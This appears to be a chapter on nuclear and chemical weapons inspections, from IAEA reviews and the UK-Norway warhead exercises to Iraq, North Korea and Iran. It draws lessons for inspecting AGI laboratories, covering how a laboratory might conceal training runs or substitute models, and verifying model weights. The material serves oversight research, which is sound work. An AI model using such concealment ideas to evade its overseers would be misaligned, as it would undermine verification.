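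The IAEA's Operational Safety Review Teams examine how a plant is run much more closely. They have carried out more than 200 missions since the early 1980s, including some in the United States and China. A team of experienced operators and engineers, mostly from other countries, typically spends about three weeks at a power station. The team watches people work, interviews staff, reads records and compares what it finds with IAEA safety standards. It then recommends improvements, and a smaller team usually returns about 18 months later to check progress.

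Reviews by invited teams are close to what a safety inspector would need at an AGI laboratory. They work because the government wants advice and the reviewers cannot punish anyone for their answers. Plant managers are probably more candid as a result, but a government that expects embarrassing findings can decline to invite a team. It can also reject the recommendations or keep the report from the public.

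### The IAEA team at Zaporizhzhia

The IAEA's longest safety monitoring under hostile conditions has been at Ukraine's six-reactor Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, the largest in Europe. Russian troops seized the plant in March 2022. An IAEA mission crossed the front line that September and left a small team there, which the agency has since replaced in rotation. The plant legally belongs to Ukraine, which asked for the team, but Russia controls which areas the team can enter.

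The team could walk around much of the site, check radiation levels and emergency generators, and report shelling and power cuts. It also continued the IAEA's normal safeguards work on the plant's nuclear material. In July 2023 it found anti-personnel mines between the inner and outer fences. That month Ukraine warned that Russia had put explosives on the roofs of some reactor buildings. The team asked to see the roofs, and about a month later the Russians let it onto the roofs of units 3 and 4, where it found no explosives. Because of the delay, the team could not tell whether explosives had been there when Ukraine gave its warning.

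Russian managers have also closed rooms that the team had previously visited. For two weeks around the end of 2023, they kept the team out of the reactor halls of units 1, 2 and 6. They repeatedly refused it access to the western parts of the turbine halls, and the IAEA has reported restrictions on its conversations with control-room staff. Those conversations can matter as much to a safety inspector as the machinery, because a tired or frightened operator may be the main danger.

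The IAEA team at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant cannot give the plant's managers orders. In 2023 Ukraine's nuclear regulator ordered all six reactors into cold shutdown, the safest state for them. The Russian managers kept one reactor hot to supply steam, and the IAEA urged them to find another source. The managers put the last reactor into cold shutdown in April 2024.

The IAEA has sometimes succeeded through persuasion at the Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. The plant lost all outside power on 23 September 2025 and relied on diesel generators for a month, until the IAEA negotiated local ceasefires that let crews repair the lines. Russia and Ukraine both wanted to avoid a nuclear accident, and each could blame the other if repairs failed. The IAEA team at the plant also gives other governments a source of information that neither army controls, although Russia controls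 much of what the team can see. The IAEA has not persuaded Russia to return the plant to Ukraine, despite resolutions by its Board demanding that Russia do so.

### What made access acceptable

Inspectors generally got the most access where the state had decided to give something up. Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors watched Soviet crews destroy banned missiles but could not enter the factory making permitted ones. South Africa dismantled its six nuclear bombs before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. After disclosing the programme in 1993, it went further than the Soviet Union had, letting IAEA inspectors visit the former weapons sites and interview people who had worked there.

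Under reciprocal agreements, governments let inspectors into places where they kept weapons, but the inspectors could see less there. New START's inspectors could count the warheads on a deployed missile but could not examine them. Access also depended on each government believing it still gained from the exchange. When Russia decided it no longer did, the United States could retaliate by closing its own bases to Russian inspectors, but this did not reopen Russia's bases.

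Safety missions to nuclear power plants are an exception to both patterns. The host keeps its reactors and does not need a matching visit abroad, yet may let foreign experts watch its staff work for weeks. The technology is civil, much of it is already known internationally, and the experts have no authority over the plant. The IAEA's inspections of civil plants in nuclear-weapon states are another exception, although those governments choose which plants to offer.

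A state-owned AGI laboratory would have few of these advantages. Its government would be expanding the capability, and much of the technology would be secret. If the United States and China each had such a laboratory, reciprocal visits might be possible, but the country that was ahead would have more to lose from them. The missile precedents suggest that the leading country might accept inspectors at the gate, or a count of equipment in the machine hall, well before it let them question researchers or examine a model.

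Even that estimate may be too optimistic, because the record includes only sites where governments accepted inspectors. It includes Votkinsk because American and Soviet negotiators found a way to check missiles without entering the factory. No arms control treaty has given foreign inspectors access to a working nuclear warhead assembly plant. Such a plant may be a closer match than the inspected sites for an AGI laboratory that its owner regards as a decisive weapon.

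## Trial inspections and measurements designed to protect secrets

Governments have rehearsed inspections at sites almost as secret as a warhead assembly plant, and physicists have built instruments that check an object without revealing what is inside. Both efforts were meant to find out whether inspectors could answer one question without learning anything else.

### Practice inspections at military sites

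Britain carried out six practice challenge inspections at government sites while diplomats were negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention. A defence minister told Parliament that the aim was to see whether Britain could demonstrate compliance and still protect its security interests (Hansard, 1990). In July 1990 the government presented the results to the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva, in a 25-page paper, *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990).

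The early inspections went badly. In *Inspections on Request*, Cooper (1990), who was technical adviser to the British delegation in Geneva, describes how inspectors had to argue for each bit of access. If they got into a building and found it empty, they became more suspicious and demanded more. The hosts responded with "random selective access", in which the host divides a sensitive area into parts and the inspectors choose a fixed share of them to enter.

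At a Royal Air Force station that stored nuclear weapons, the inspectors could choose 20 per cent of the visible bunkers to inspect. They waited while the hosts covered sensitive features, and the hosts' staff submitted to checks that they were carrying nothing out. Some of the chosen bunkers contained nuclear weapons. The inspectors had no portable instrument to confirm that the weapons were not chemical, though Cooper thought the instruments that became available soon afterwards would have made this simple.

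Another of the sites designed and made components for nuclear weapons. The hosts divided its most sensitive building into about forty zones, whose boundaries did not always follow the walls. The inspectors could choose up to 20 per cent of the zones (eight) to inspect. Covers hid the equipment inside. According to Cooper, the inspectors, one of whom was a nuclear scientist, could not work out what the building was for or how much material it handled.

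A draw of eight zones would usually miss a single hiding place, so Cooper went too far in also thinking that the inspectors' free choice practically ruled out chemical weapons anywhere in the building. A host's willingness to accept the draw is some evidence of innocence, because a guilty host would risk being caught, but it is weaker evidence than Cooper suggests. His account is good evidence that the method protects secrets, but he describes no exercise in which the hosts hid a mock chemical weapon, so it is poor evidence that inspectors would catch a host that cheated.

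France followed with a trial inspection in June 1990 at an army ammunition depot that it called "not particularly sensitive", and concluded that it needed more trials. That August, American and Soviet negotiators reached preliminary agreement on two trial challenge inspections, according to a chronology printed with Cooper's article. Britain and Germany reported on two joint practice inspections in February 1991 (CBW Events' *United Kingdom and the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations*).

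By 2002 India, Pakistan, the United States and several other countries had held trial challenge inspections, some with OPCW representatives taking part. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, points out that these trials used teams of about ten, too small for a large military or industrial site. In a workshop Tucker organised, participants considered a hypothetical inspection of a 700-acre chemical complex. It would have taken 30 inspectors, but the two airlines flying there had room for only ten each per flight.

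A British official, John Walker, told the same workshop that no building was too sensitive for some form of access. He also warned hosts against being too helpful, because inspectors then felt they were being led and grew suspicious.

The United States has continued to hold exercises, mainly to train hosts. A week-long exercise at a South Carolina air base in January 2019 tested how the Air Force's assistance teams would respond to a challenge inspection (Salazar 2019, *International Chemical Weapons Convention Treaty tested at JB Charleston*). A mock inspection in Kansas had a similar purpose (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *McConnell Serves as Pathfinder for Chemical Inspections*).

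### How an information barrier works

A cloth cover stops an inspector from seeing a warhead, but it does not stop radiation. The neutrons and gamma rays coming through a closed container can reveal what the warhead is made of and how much material it contains. An information barrier is a device that takes such measurements and shows the inspectors only an agreed answer. It works roughly like this:

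1. The two sides agree on what to check, for example whether a container holds plutonium above a certain purity.
2. They design the instrument together. The host checks that it cannot leak secrets, which specialists call certification, and the inspectors check that it measures honestly, which they call authentication.
3. The host places the closed container in front of the detector.
4. A processor compares the readings with the agreed thresholds.
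5. A green or red light comes on, and the device deletes the readings.

Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains that the inspectors could use the measuring device to collect secret data, and the host could rig it so that a harmless object passes as a warhead. Each side would therefore like to be the last to handle the device. The problem gets worse after a measurement, because the inspectors then have the most reason to take the processor apart and the host has the most reason to forbid it.

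Britain and Norway partly solved the problem with a device built from ordinary commercial electronics in replaceable modules. Before a measurement, the inspectors could ask the host to swap any module, which they could then examine thoroughly. After the measurement, they could examine every module except the one that had processed the data.

### The Trilateral Initiative

The Trilateral Initiative, which the IAEA, Russia and the United States ran from 1996 to 2002, was the most ambitious plan to use an information barrier on real weapon material. According to Shea's *The Trilateral Initiative*, it aimed to let the two countries place classified forms of plutonium and uranium from weapons under permanent IAEA monitoring. Ordinary safeguards were unsuitable because inspectors would have learned about the weapon's design by measuring the exact weight and composition of each piece.

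The three parties settled on three properties for plutonium, which VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, from a Vienna research centre, lists as its presence, its isotopic composition and its mass. Plutonium counts as weapon-grade if at least 93 per cent of it is the isotope plutonium-239. The planned instrument would have combined two measurements. Gamma rays show the proportions of the isotopes. Neutrons that arrive in bursts show roughly how much plutonium-240 is present, because that isotope splits spontaneously. Dividing one result by the other gives the total:

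total plutonium ≈ mass of plutonium-240 ÷ fraction that is plutonium-240

If the neutron measurement indicated 120 grams of plutonium-240 and the gamma-ray measurement showed that it made up 6 per cent of the metal, the container would hold about 2 kilograms of plutonium. The inspectors would see none of these figures, only whether the plutonium had passed.

If the agreed minimum were 2 kilograms and the original component held 4, the host could keep half and still get a green light. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston object to thresholds in general because the host knows exactly what it can get away with. Calibration would have been another weakness, because the inspectors would have had to use unclassified samples that might be quite unlike the secret ones.

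The initiative produced a draft agreement and options for paying for the inspections, but neither country had made a legal commitment (Shea, 2001, *Report on the Trilateral Initiative*). The work stopped in 2002 after political relations changed, with no weapon material under the new system. Scientists kept developing the instrument meant for these inspections and demonstrated a prototype in 2009.

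### Britain and Norway dismantle a mock bomb

In June 2009, Britain and Norway rehearsed a whole inspection, from the arrival of a bomb to the storage of its core. Norway played "Torland", a nuclear-armed state dismantling one of its last ten "Odin" bombs, and Britain played the inspectors from "Luvania", a state without nuclear weapons. The mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010) describes the exercise in detail.

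The hosts took away the inspectors' phones and watches, issued numbered notepads and read every note before it left the building. They covered tools and marked off areas the inspectors could not enter. They supplied all the equipment used in the secure area, and their own staff took the measurements while the inspectors watched. Nobody checked this equipment for tampering during the exercise, although the two countries called such checks vital.

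The inspectors had one safeguard of their own. They stuck glitter to the host's seals in a random pattern, photographed it, and later compared old and new pictures on their own computer to see whether anyone had swapped a seal. The method worked well, but some seals peeled off painted walls, and the inspectors could hardly seal the vehicles. They also could not seal the covered tools that staff needed for the work, any of which might have hidden a radioactive source or a container for smuggling material out.

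The information barrier showed a green light all four times. The inspectors reported high confidence that the declared object had passed through the whole process, and the hosts were satisfied that they had lost no secrets. But nothing the inspectors did could show that the object had been an Odin bomb to begin with, and even a perfect record of its movements would be worth little if it was a fake. Specialists call this the initialization problem.

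An inspectorate at an AGI laboratory would have the same difficulty. It might seal a computer, watch it for a week and thoroughly test the model on it, and still not know whether this was the model the laboratory's researchers used.

A second exercise, in December 2010, went less smoothly. Britain hosted it this time, in a part of its Atomic Weapons Establishment not involved in dismantling warheads. The hosts had instructions to put security first and to respond to requests instead of offering help. The Norwegian inspectors received no building plans and could not find out how the weapon container was made. They misunderstood what the building was for, partly because the hosts' descriptions were ambiguous. Fire and explosives rules restricted them further.

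According to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the inspectors left with an incomplete picture of the building and could not identify routes for removing material. Nor could they judge how easily the host might defeat the seals or trick the radiation detector. The British hosts were not trying to cheat, but their ordinary caution made the visit inconclusive. This is perhaps the most relevant finding for a laboratory whose security staff would have similar instructions.

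The two countries later improved the information barrier so that it could check real plutonium. In autumn 2012 they tested it at Dounreay in Scotland on samples of hundreds of grams, with Euratom inspectors present, and then had to correct the analysis to improve its accuracy. They still call the barrier a research tool and say that several obstacles would make it hard to use in a real inspection.

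The two governments also distinguish trust, a belief about the other side's intentions, from confidence, which rests on evidence. Hosts and inspectors grew friendlier during the 2009 exercise. Friendlier relations make the work easier, but the governments warn that inspectors can come to mistake their trust in the hosts for confidence in the process.

### Asking an easier question

Larger groups have since repeated and varied these exercises. IPNDV's *Walkthrough Exercise Summary* reports on a walkthrough by a partnership of states with and without nuclear weapons. Participants concluded that existing ideas "should make possible" multinational monitoring of dismantlement, but they based this judgement on walking through a procedure and did not measure how often it works. The United States and Britain went further in 2010 and 2011. Officials playing two nuclear-armed states negotiated which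 instruments to use, then used them during a monitoring visit (Hauck and Russell, 2016, *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise*).

On 8 March 2023, in a multinational exercise, the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, and its partners inspected a former air defence site near Menzingen, Switzerland, to verify that it contained *no* nuclear weapons. *Menzingen Verification Experiment* (Podvig, 2023) describes a hypothetical treaty under which Russia and the United States would move short-range nuclear weapons away from the bases where their aircraft and missiles are kept. Inspectors would visit the empty stores and use radiation measurements to check that any suspicious object there was not nuclear. This would avoid the hardest problem, measuring a real warhead without revealing secrets.

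The inspectors used two types of radiation measurement, supported by satellite images, and the organisers judged the approach viable. The site was easy in one respect, since the Swiss army lent it, supplied equipment and had no nuclear weapons to conceal. The idea would still apply quite well to AI, because confirming that a hall contains no AI chips should expose far fewer secrets than finding out what a hall full of them is computing. Instruments for inspecting AI chips in operation raise separate problems.

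### Comparing warheads without recording a picture

An information barrier collects secrets and then hides them. Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a way to avoid collecting them, first at a conference in 2012 and then in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, published in *Nature* in 2014. They borrowed the idea of a zero-knowledge proof from cryptography, where one person convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

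Glaser and colleagues explain the method with marbles. Alice wants to show Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, putting the same secret number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that she has been honest. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair. If the totals match, the bags must have held equal numbers, but Bob cannot tell how many marbles came from the bags.

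For warheads, the marbles become bubbles. The detectors contain droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, so they have no electronics for either side to tamper with. A beam of neutrons passes through the warhead, and denser parts let fewer through to the detectors behind. Before the inspection, the host secretly loads each detector with the number of bubbles that a genuine warhead would block:

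bubbles loaded beforehand = *N*max − bubbles expected behind a genuine warhead

*N*max is the number of bubbles a detector would show with nothing in the way. Suppose it is 1,200, and a genuine warhead would let through enough neutrons to make 300 bubbles at one position. The host preloads the detector there with 900 bubbles. If the inspected warhead is identical to the genuine one, it adds 300, and the detector shows 1,200. Every other detector also shows about 1,200, with random variation of around 35, so the inspectors see a flat pattern and learn nothing about the design.

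A dishonest host could load the detectors to match a fake warhead. To guard against this, the inspectors randomly choose which of two sets of detectors goes behind the item under test and which goes behind a warhead they already believe is genuine. A cheating host has an even chance of passing one round. Glaser (2015) puts the inspectors' confidence at 50 per cent after the first round and 95 per cent after the fifth. A mismatch could also reveal part of the secret design, which further discourages cheating.

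Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, work out a harder case with ten items. The host presents nine fakes, with nine detector sets loaded to match them, beside one genuine reference warhead. The one honest set ends up behind the genuine warhead a tenth of the time, and the cheat succeeds. Otherwise there is a mismatch, which the test might miss, say, 10 per cent of the time:

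chance of escaping = 1/10 + (9/10 × 1/10) = 19 per cent

A second independent round would cut this to under 4 per cent.

The same team carried out the first physical test. They hid two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium under an aluminium hood and used seven detectors. When the hidden pattern matched the reference, the readings varied no more than chance would predict. The team then tried four fakes and clearly detected three: one with the cubes swapped from left to right, one with a steel cube added and one with a steel cube removed. The fourth, with an aluminium cube in place of a steel one, was harder to detect. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 1.3 per cent of the time, so the team recommended a stricter criterion or repeated tests for fakes this close to the reference.

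These data are better than those from the military exercises because the researchers planted violations and counted how many the instrument detected. But they used ordinary metals, one viewing angle and one neutron energy. Later experiments used different physical methods. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* reports comparisons that are sensitive to individual isotopes, with an extra filter masking the object. Inspectors could still work out the combined mass of the object and filter, which gives an upper limit on the object's mass. To make that limit uninformative, the host would need a filter containing one or two kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium.

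All these comparisons require a genuine warhead as a reference, as *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) notes. Philippe and colleagues suggest taking one from a deployed missile that the inspectors choose, since a government is unlikely to put fakes on its working missiles. That would require access to missile bases, which American and Russian inspectors no longer have. Researchers are still refining the method and have not fully worked out an optimal protocol, according to *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads*.

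A version for AI models would be easier in one way, because standard cryptography can already show that two files of weights are identical without revealing either. This could help an inspectorate check that a laboratory had not altered a model since its last safety test, provided the laboratory was running that file. The comparison would not show whether the model was safe, because there is no reference model that everyone accepts as safe.

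### Hosts who wanted the inspectors to succeed

Almost every host in these trials hoped the inspection would work. Participants at a 2011 workshop in London observed that failure would reflect badly on the host as well as the inspectors. A government hiding a violation would want the inspection to fail, and would have months or years to prepare.

After the 2009 exercise, the British and Norwegian teams identified several moments when the host could have removed material or staged a deception. They doubted that a real host would take the risk, because it could not have predicted these opportunities and was unlikely to get them again. This is more reassuring about an opportunist than about a state that designs the building, writes the safety rules and supplies the cameras, because such a state can create its own opportunities, which nobody in the exercise tried to do.

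A more demanding trial would have the hosts hide something on some visits and nothing on others, without telling the inspectors which. The organisers could then count missed violations and false accusations. They would need many visits, because even finding all of ten hidden violations would be statistically compatible with a method that misses about a quarter of violations.

A government could run such a trial at its own AI laboratory now, without a treaty or foreign inspectors. It might ask one team to conceal an undeclared training run and another to find it under managed access. The results would still somewhat overstate how well inspectors detect concealment, because staff playing a role lose nothing if they are caught.

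## Refused access in Iraq, North Korea and Iran

North Korea, Iraq and Iran all shut inspectors out of places the inspectors had good reason to see. All three had far more at stake than a host in an inspection exercise. North Korea refused a request for access made under an agreement it had signed. Iraq obstructed inspections that the Security Council had imposed after a war. Iran has kept inspectors away from its damaged nuclear sites since Israel and the United States bombed them.

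### North Korea's two waste sites

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement did not take effect until April 1992. In May 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all of it in 1990, from damaged fuel rods at its Yongbyon nuclear centre. Ninety grams is about one per cent of the IAEA's significant quantity.

Inspectors wiped surfaces in the plant where operators had dissolved the fuel to extract plutonium, and laboratories used the samples to date the work. One isotope, plutonium-241, turns into americium-241 with a half-life of 14.3 years. Extraction removes the americium, so each fresh batch starts with none. The ratio of the two isotopes then gives the batch's age:

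years since extraction ≈ (14.3 ÷ ln 2) × ln(1 + americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241)

A batch of plutonium has about 5 atoms of americium-241 for every 100 of plutonium-241 after one year, about 10 after two years and about 16 after three. The samples indicated that North Korea had extracted plutonium in 1989, 1990 and 1991. If it had done so only once, every sample should have given the same date. The plutonium in the waste also had a different mix of isotopes from the plutonium that North Korea had shown the inspectors. The country had probably made more plutonium than it declared, but the inspectors could not tell from the samples whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

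The rest of the waste might have settled the question, and American satellite photographs showed two places at Yongbyon that looked like waste stores. Workers had been disguising them, in one case with earth and newly planted trees. In February 1993 Hans Blix, then the IAEA's Director General, asked for a special inspection of both. North Korea replied that they were military sites with no connection to nuclear work. It also objected that the IAEA was relying on intelligence from the United States, with which North Korea was still formally at war.

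The IAEA's Board studied the photographs in a closed meeting and gave North Korea a month to comply. North Korea instead announced in March that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, with China voting against. The Council asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect, but kept refusing access to the two sites.

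In spring 1994 North Korea removed about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor without letting inspectors choose any for measurement. Measuring the right rods would have shown whether the fuel was the reactor's first load or a replacement, and so roughly how much plutonium the country could have extracted earlier. The IAEA reported that the opportunity to select and measure those rods was gone.

The United States then sought sanctions, and the Pentagon prepared plans to strike Yongbyon. Former President Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June, and in October the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea would freeze its plutonium plants under IAEA monitoring in exchange for two power reactors and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year. It would not have to satisfy the IAEA about its past nuclear activities until much of the reactor project was complete, and the project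 never reached that stage.

IAEA inspectors never got the access Blix had requested to the two waste sites. But the deal probably achieved more than a visit would have, because inspectors stayed at Yongbyon for eight years and could confirm that nobody was extracting plutonium from the 8,000 rods, which held enough for several bombs. The deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors, again announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003, and tested a bomb in 2006.

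### Compulsory inspections in Iraq

Security Council Resolution 687 of April 1991 required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and its missiles with ranges above 150 kilometres. An embargo on Iraqi oil would stay until inspectors confirmed that Iraq had complied. The IAEA took on the nuclear work and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), took on the rest. Their inspectors could enter any site without warning, take documents away and fly their own aircraft over the country, which were broader powers than any arms control treaty gives inspectors. Iraq accepted these terms because it had just lost a war and might otherwise have faced another.

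Iraq obstructed the inspectors from the first months. In June 1991 soldiers fired over the heads of a team that was photographing trucks loaded with uranium-enrichment equipment. In September a team of 44 under David Kay, an American IAEA official, searched an office building in Baghdad and found papers from the secret bomb programme. Iraqi officials demanded the papers back. When the inspectors refused, Iraqi guards held them in the car park for four days. The inspectors slept in and around their vehicles and gave interviews by satellite telephone. The Security Council insisted that Iraq release them with the papers, and Iraq did. The documents showed that Iraq had been designing a nuclear weapon, which it had denied.

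Inspectors fared worse in July 1992, when Iraq kept an UNSCOM team out of its agriculture ministry for about three weeks. The two sides eventually agreed on a different team, with no members from the countries that had led the war against Iraq. That team found nothing of interest, but by then Iraq had had ample time to remove any files.

Inspectors did better when they could check Iraq's statements against records from other sources. Foreign suppliers' records showed that Iraq had imported many tonnes of bacterial growth medium, far more than its hospitals needed, and officials could not explain where it had gone. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological warfare agents. The next month Hussein Kamel, President Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then handed over more than half a million pages of documents that it said he had hidden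 on a farm. UNSCOM had already worked out that Iraq was lying, but most of the details emerged only after Kamel defected.

### The presidential sites and the spying dispute

By late 1997 the dispute had moved to compounds that Iraq called presidential sites. Iraq regarded searches there as an affront to its sovereignty and a threat to Saddam Hussein's safety. The United States threatened air strikes, and in February 1998 UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan negotiated special terms in Baghdad. Inspectors could enter eight named sites, which contained about a thousand buildings in total, but only in a special group that included senior diplomats. They visited in March and April and found no banned weapons. At the sites outside Baghdad, they found no documents or computers either. Iraq had had months to clear the buildings, so the visits established little beyond the principle of access.

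Iraq had long accused UNSCOM of spying. In early 1999 *The Washington Post* and other American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's operations and equipment to listen to Iraqi military and security communications. Some eavesdropping had helped the inspectors, since guards talking by radio might reveal where they were moving files. But the units that hid weapons documents also protected Saddam Hussein, so the same conversations could reveal where he was. Many inspectors were on loan from governments, which made it hard for UNSCOM to show that their first loyalty was to the UN.

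In December 1998 UNSCOM's head, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq was not cooperating fully. He withdrew his staff on American advice, and the United States and Britain began four days of bombing almost immediately. The strikes hit suspected weapons sites as well as headquarters and barracks of the security forces around Saddam Hussein. Iraq had stopped working with the inspectors, and after the bombing it refused to let them back for almost four years. It did not expel them in 1998, although politicians often said later that it had.

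The Council replaced UNSCOM with a body whose inspectors were UN employees rather than on loan from governments. In November 2002, as American forces gathered in the Gulf, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which cancelled the special terms for presidential sites. Inspections resumed that month. In less than four months the new body carried out 731 inspections and the IAEA more than two hundred. Inspectors found that one type of Iraqi missile exceeded the permitted range and supervised the destruction of about 70. In March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, by then the IAEA's Director General, told the Council that his inspectors had found no plausible sign of a revived nuclear programme, and that documents about an alleged uranium purchase from Niger were fake. The inspectors left on 18 March, and the American-led invasion began two days later.

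### What Iraq turned out to have

The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than a thousand people, searched the country after the invasion, when no Iraqi government could obstruct it. It reported in 2004 that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons, had secretly destroyed nearly all its undeclared stockpiles in 1991, and had not restarted its nuclear programme. It also concluded that Saddam Hussein meant to resume some weapons work once sanctions ended. Searchers found some old chemical shells, but nothing like the arsenal the American and British governments had described.

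The inspectors' own findings proved sound by comparison. IAEA inspectors had missed Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991, but those working under the Council's resolutions uncovered and dismantled it. UNSCOM destroyed tens of thousands of chemical munitions and Iraq's main biological weapons factory. The inspectors had more difficulty proving that no weapons remained, because Iraq had kept poor records of what it destroyed in 1991 and they could not match what it had made with what was left. They reported the difference as "unaccounted for", which governments that already believed Iraq had the weapons took to mean "hidden".

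When an inspectorate reports that it cannot verify something, other governments can treat the finding as grounds for war, even against a state that has nothing left to reveal. An AI inspectorate would constantly face this problem because no laboratory could prove that it had deleted every copy of a model. The inspectorate would need to state plainly which gaps in verification are suspicious and which would exist even in an honest laboratory.

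Sanctions were also a weaker incentive for Iraq to cooperate because it had reason to doubt that cooperation would end them. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said that the United States would not agree to lift sanctions just because Iraq had met its obligations on weapons.

### Sampling at Parchin

Iran's best-known refusal before 2025 concerned one building at Parchin, a military complex near Tehran. The IAEA had information that Iran had installed a large steel chamber there for explosives tests relevant to nuclear weapons. Inspectors had visited other parts of Parchin in 2005 and found nothing unusual. When they asked to see the building in 2012, Iran refused, saying that Parchin was a conventional military site and that it had already let them in. Iran had stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which it followed voluntarily from 2003 to 2006. The IAEA did not invoke its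 right to a special inspection.

While the two sides argued, satellite photographs showed work crews demolishing nearby structures, moving soil and laying asphalt. Iran granted access only as part of a larger bargain. In July 2015 it accepted a nuclear deal with six world powers in return for relief from sanctions, and on the same day it agreed with the IAEA on a timetable for answering questions about its past nuclear work.

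That September, Iranian technicians took the wipe samples inside the building themselves, following procedures that the IAEA set and monitored. Critics thought it absurd to let a suspect collect the evidence, but the IAEA said it could vouch for the samples. Yukiya Amano, then its Director General, visited the building, which was empty and recently renovated. Laboratories found two particles that appeared to be processed natural uranium, too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material there. The IAEA rejected Iran's claim that the building had stored chemicals for explosives. It also reported that the construction work had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened. The Board closed the inquiry in December.

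The arrangement let Iran say that no foreigner had taken samples at a military base, while still giving the IAEA samples from one. That compromise is fair if the evidence lasts. At Parchin, the arrangement came more than three years late, and by then inspectors could no longer tell what the building had been for.

### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities. Israel started bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day (Murphy, 2026), and the United States attacked three of them on 22 June. Israel must have planned its campaign long before the vote, but the timing gave Iran no reason to believe that inspections and attacks were unrelated.

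The IAEA (2025) reports that it halted inspections in Iran for safety reasons and that Iran agreed. The halt became a refusal of access on 2 July, after the fighting had ended, when Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

Iran did not refuse all access at first. In September Rafael Grossi, Amano's successor, and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspecting every declared site. By November inspectors had returned to many undamaged facilities but to none of the bombed ones. The Board then passed a resolution demanding detailed reports on Iran's uranium, and Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that Iran had already called the agreement void and had taken no steps to carry it out. The resolution gave Iran an occasion to end the agreement, but inspectors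 probably would not have visited the bombed sites even if the Board had not passed it.

In February 2026 IAEA analysts saw regular traffic in satellite images of the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium. The IAEA asked to check the contents, but Iran refused, saying the tunnels had been illegally attacked. On 28 February the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again, and their attacks killed its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei.

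The most promising opening came from an agreement between governments. President Trump, President Masoud Pezeshkian and the prime minister of Pakistan, which had mediated, signed the Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding on 17 June, according to NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026). In paragraph 8, which Semafor printed, the United States and Iran agreed to deal with the enriched uranium through a mechanism they would work out later. At a minimum, Iran would dilute it on site under IAEA supervision. The United States also agreed to end the Board's resolutions against Iran, but only as part of a final deal, according to Fortune (2026).

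Within a week, the parties disagreed about what they had signed. Grossi argued that the IAEA could not supervise the work without inspecting, and said that inspections were "going to happen". A day earlier, Iran's foreign ministry had said that no visits to the bombed sites were planned, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's sites* (2026). A senior Iranian diplomat then said that access would have to wait for a final agreement and practical steps to end all sanctions. Xinhua's *IAEA head says "initial exchange" held with Iran over nuclear inspections* (2026) reports both this statement and Grossi's account of a first technical meeting. The memorandum allowed 60 days for a broader settlement, but by late November the talks were deadlocked.

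The Board had meanwhile put off reporting Iran to the Security Council at five meetings in a row, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States. It reported Iran on 9 September 2026 by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions and Russia, China and Niger voting against (Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026)). After the previous referral, in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to stop some nuclear work and then imposed sanctions. This time Russia and China openly sided with Iran, and AFP describes the referral as largely symbolic because either could veto new sanctions.

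The older sanctions are in dispute as well. Britain, France and Germany used a procedure in the 2015 deal to restore them in September 2025. In the debate transcribed in the UN's *Non-proliferation*, Britain defended that step and China urged the Council to treat the sanctions as expired. Iran can therefore tell its trading partners that two permanent members do not recognise the penalties for its refusal.

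### What the IAEA could still say in November 2026

The last firm figures for Iran's stockpile are for 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. Iran then had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), published in June. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of it, and the IAEA calculated the rest from the plants' past operating records. If all of it were enriched to 60 per cent, it would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Bombs normally use uranium enriched to about 90 per cent, a short further step from 60.

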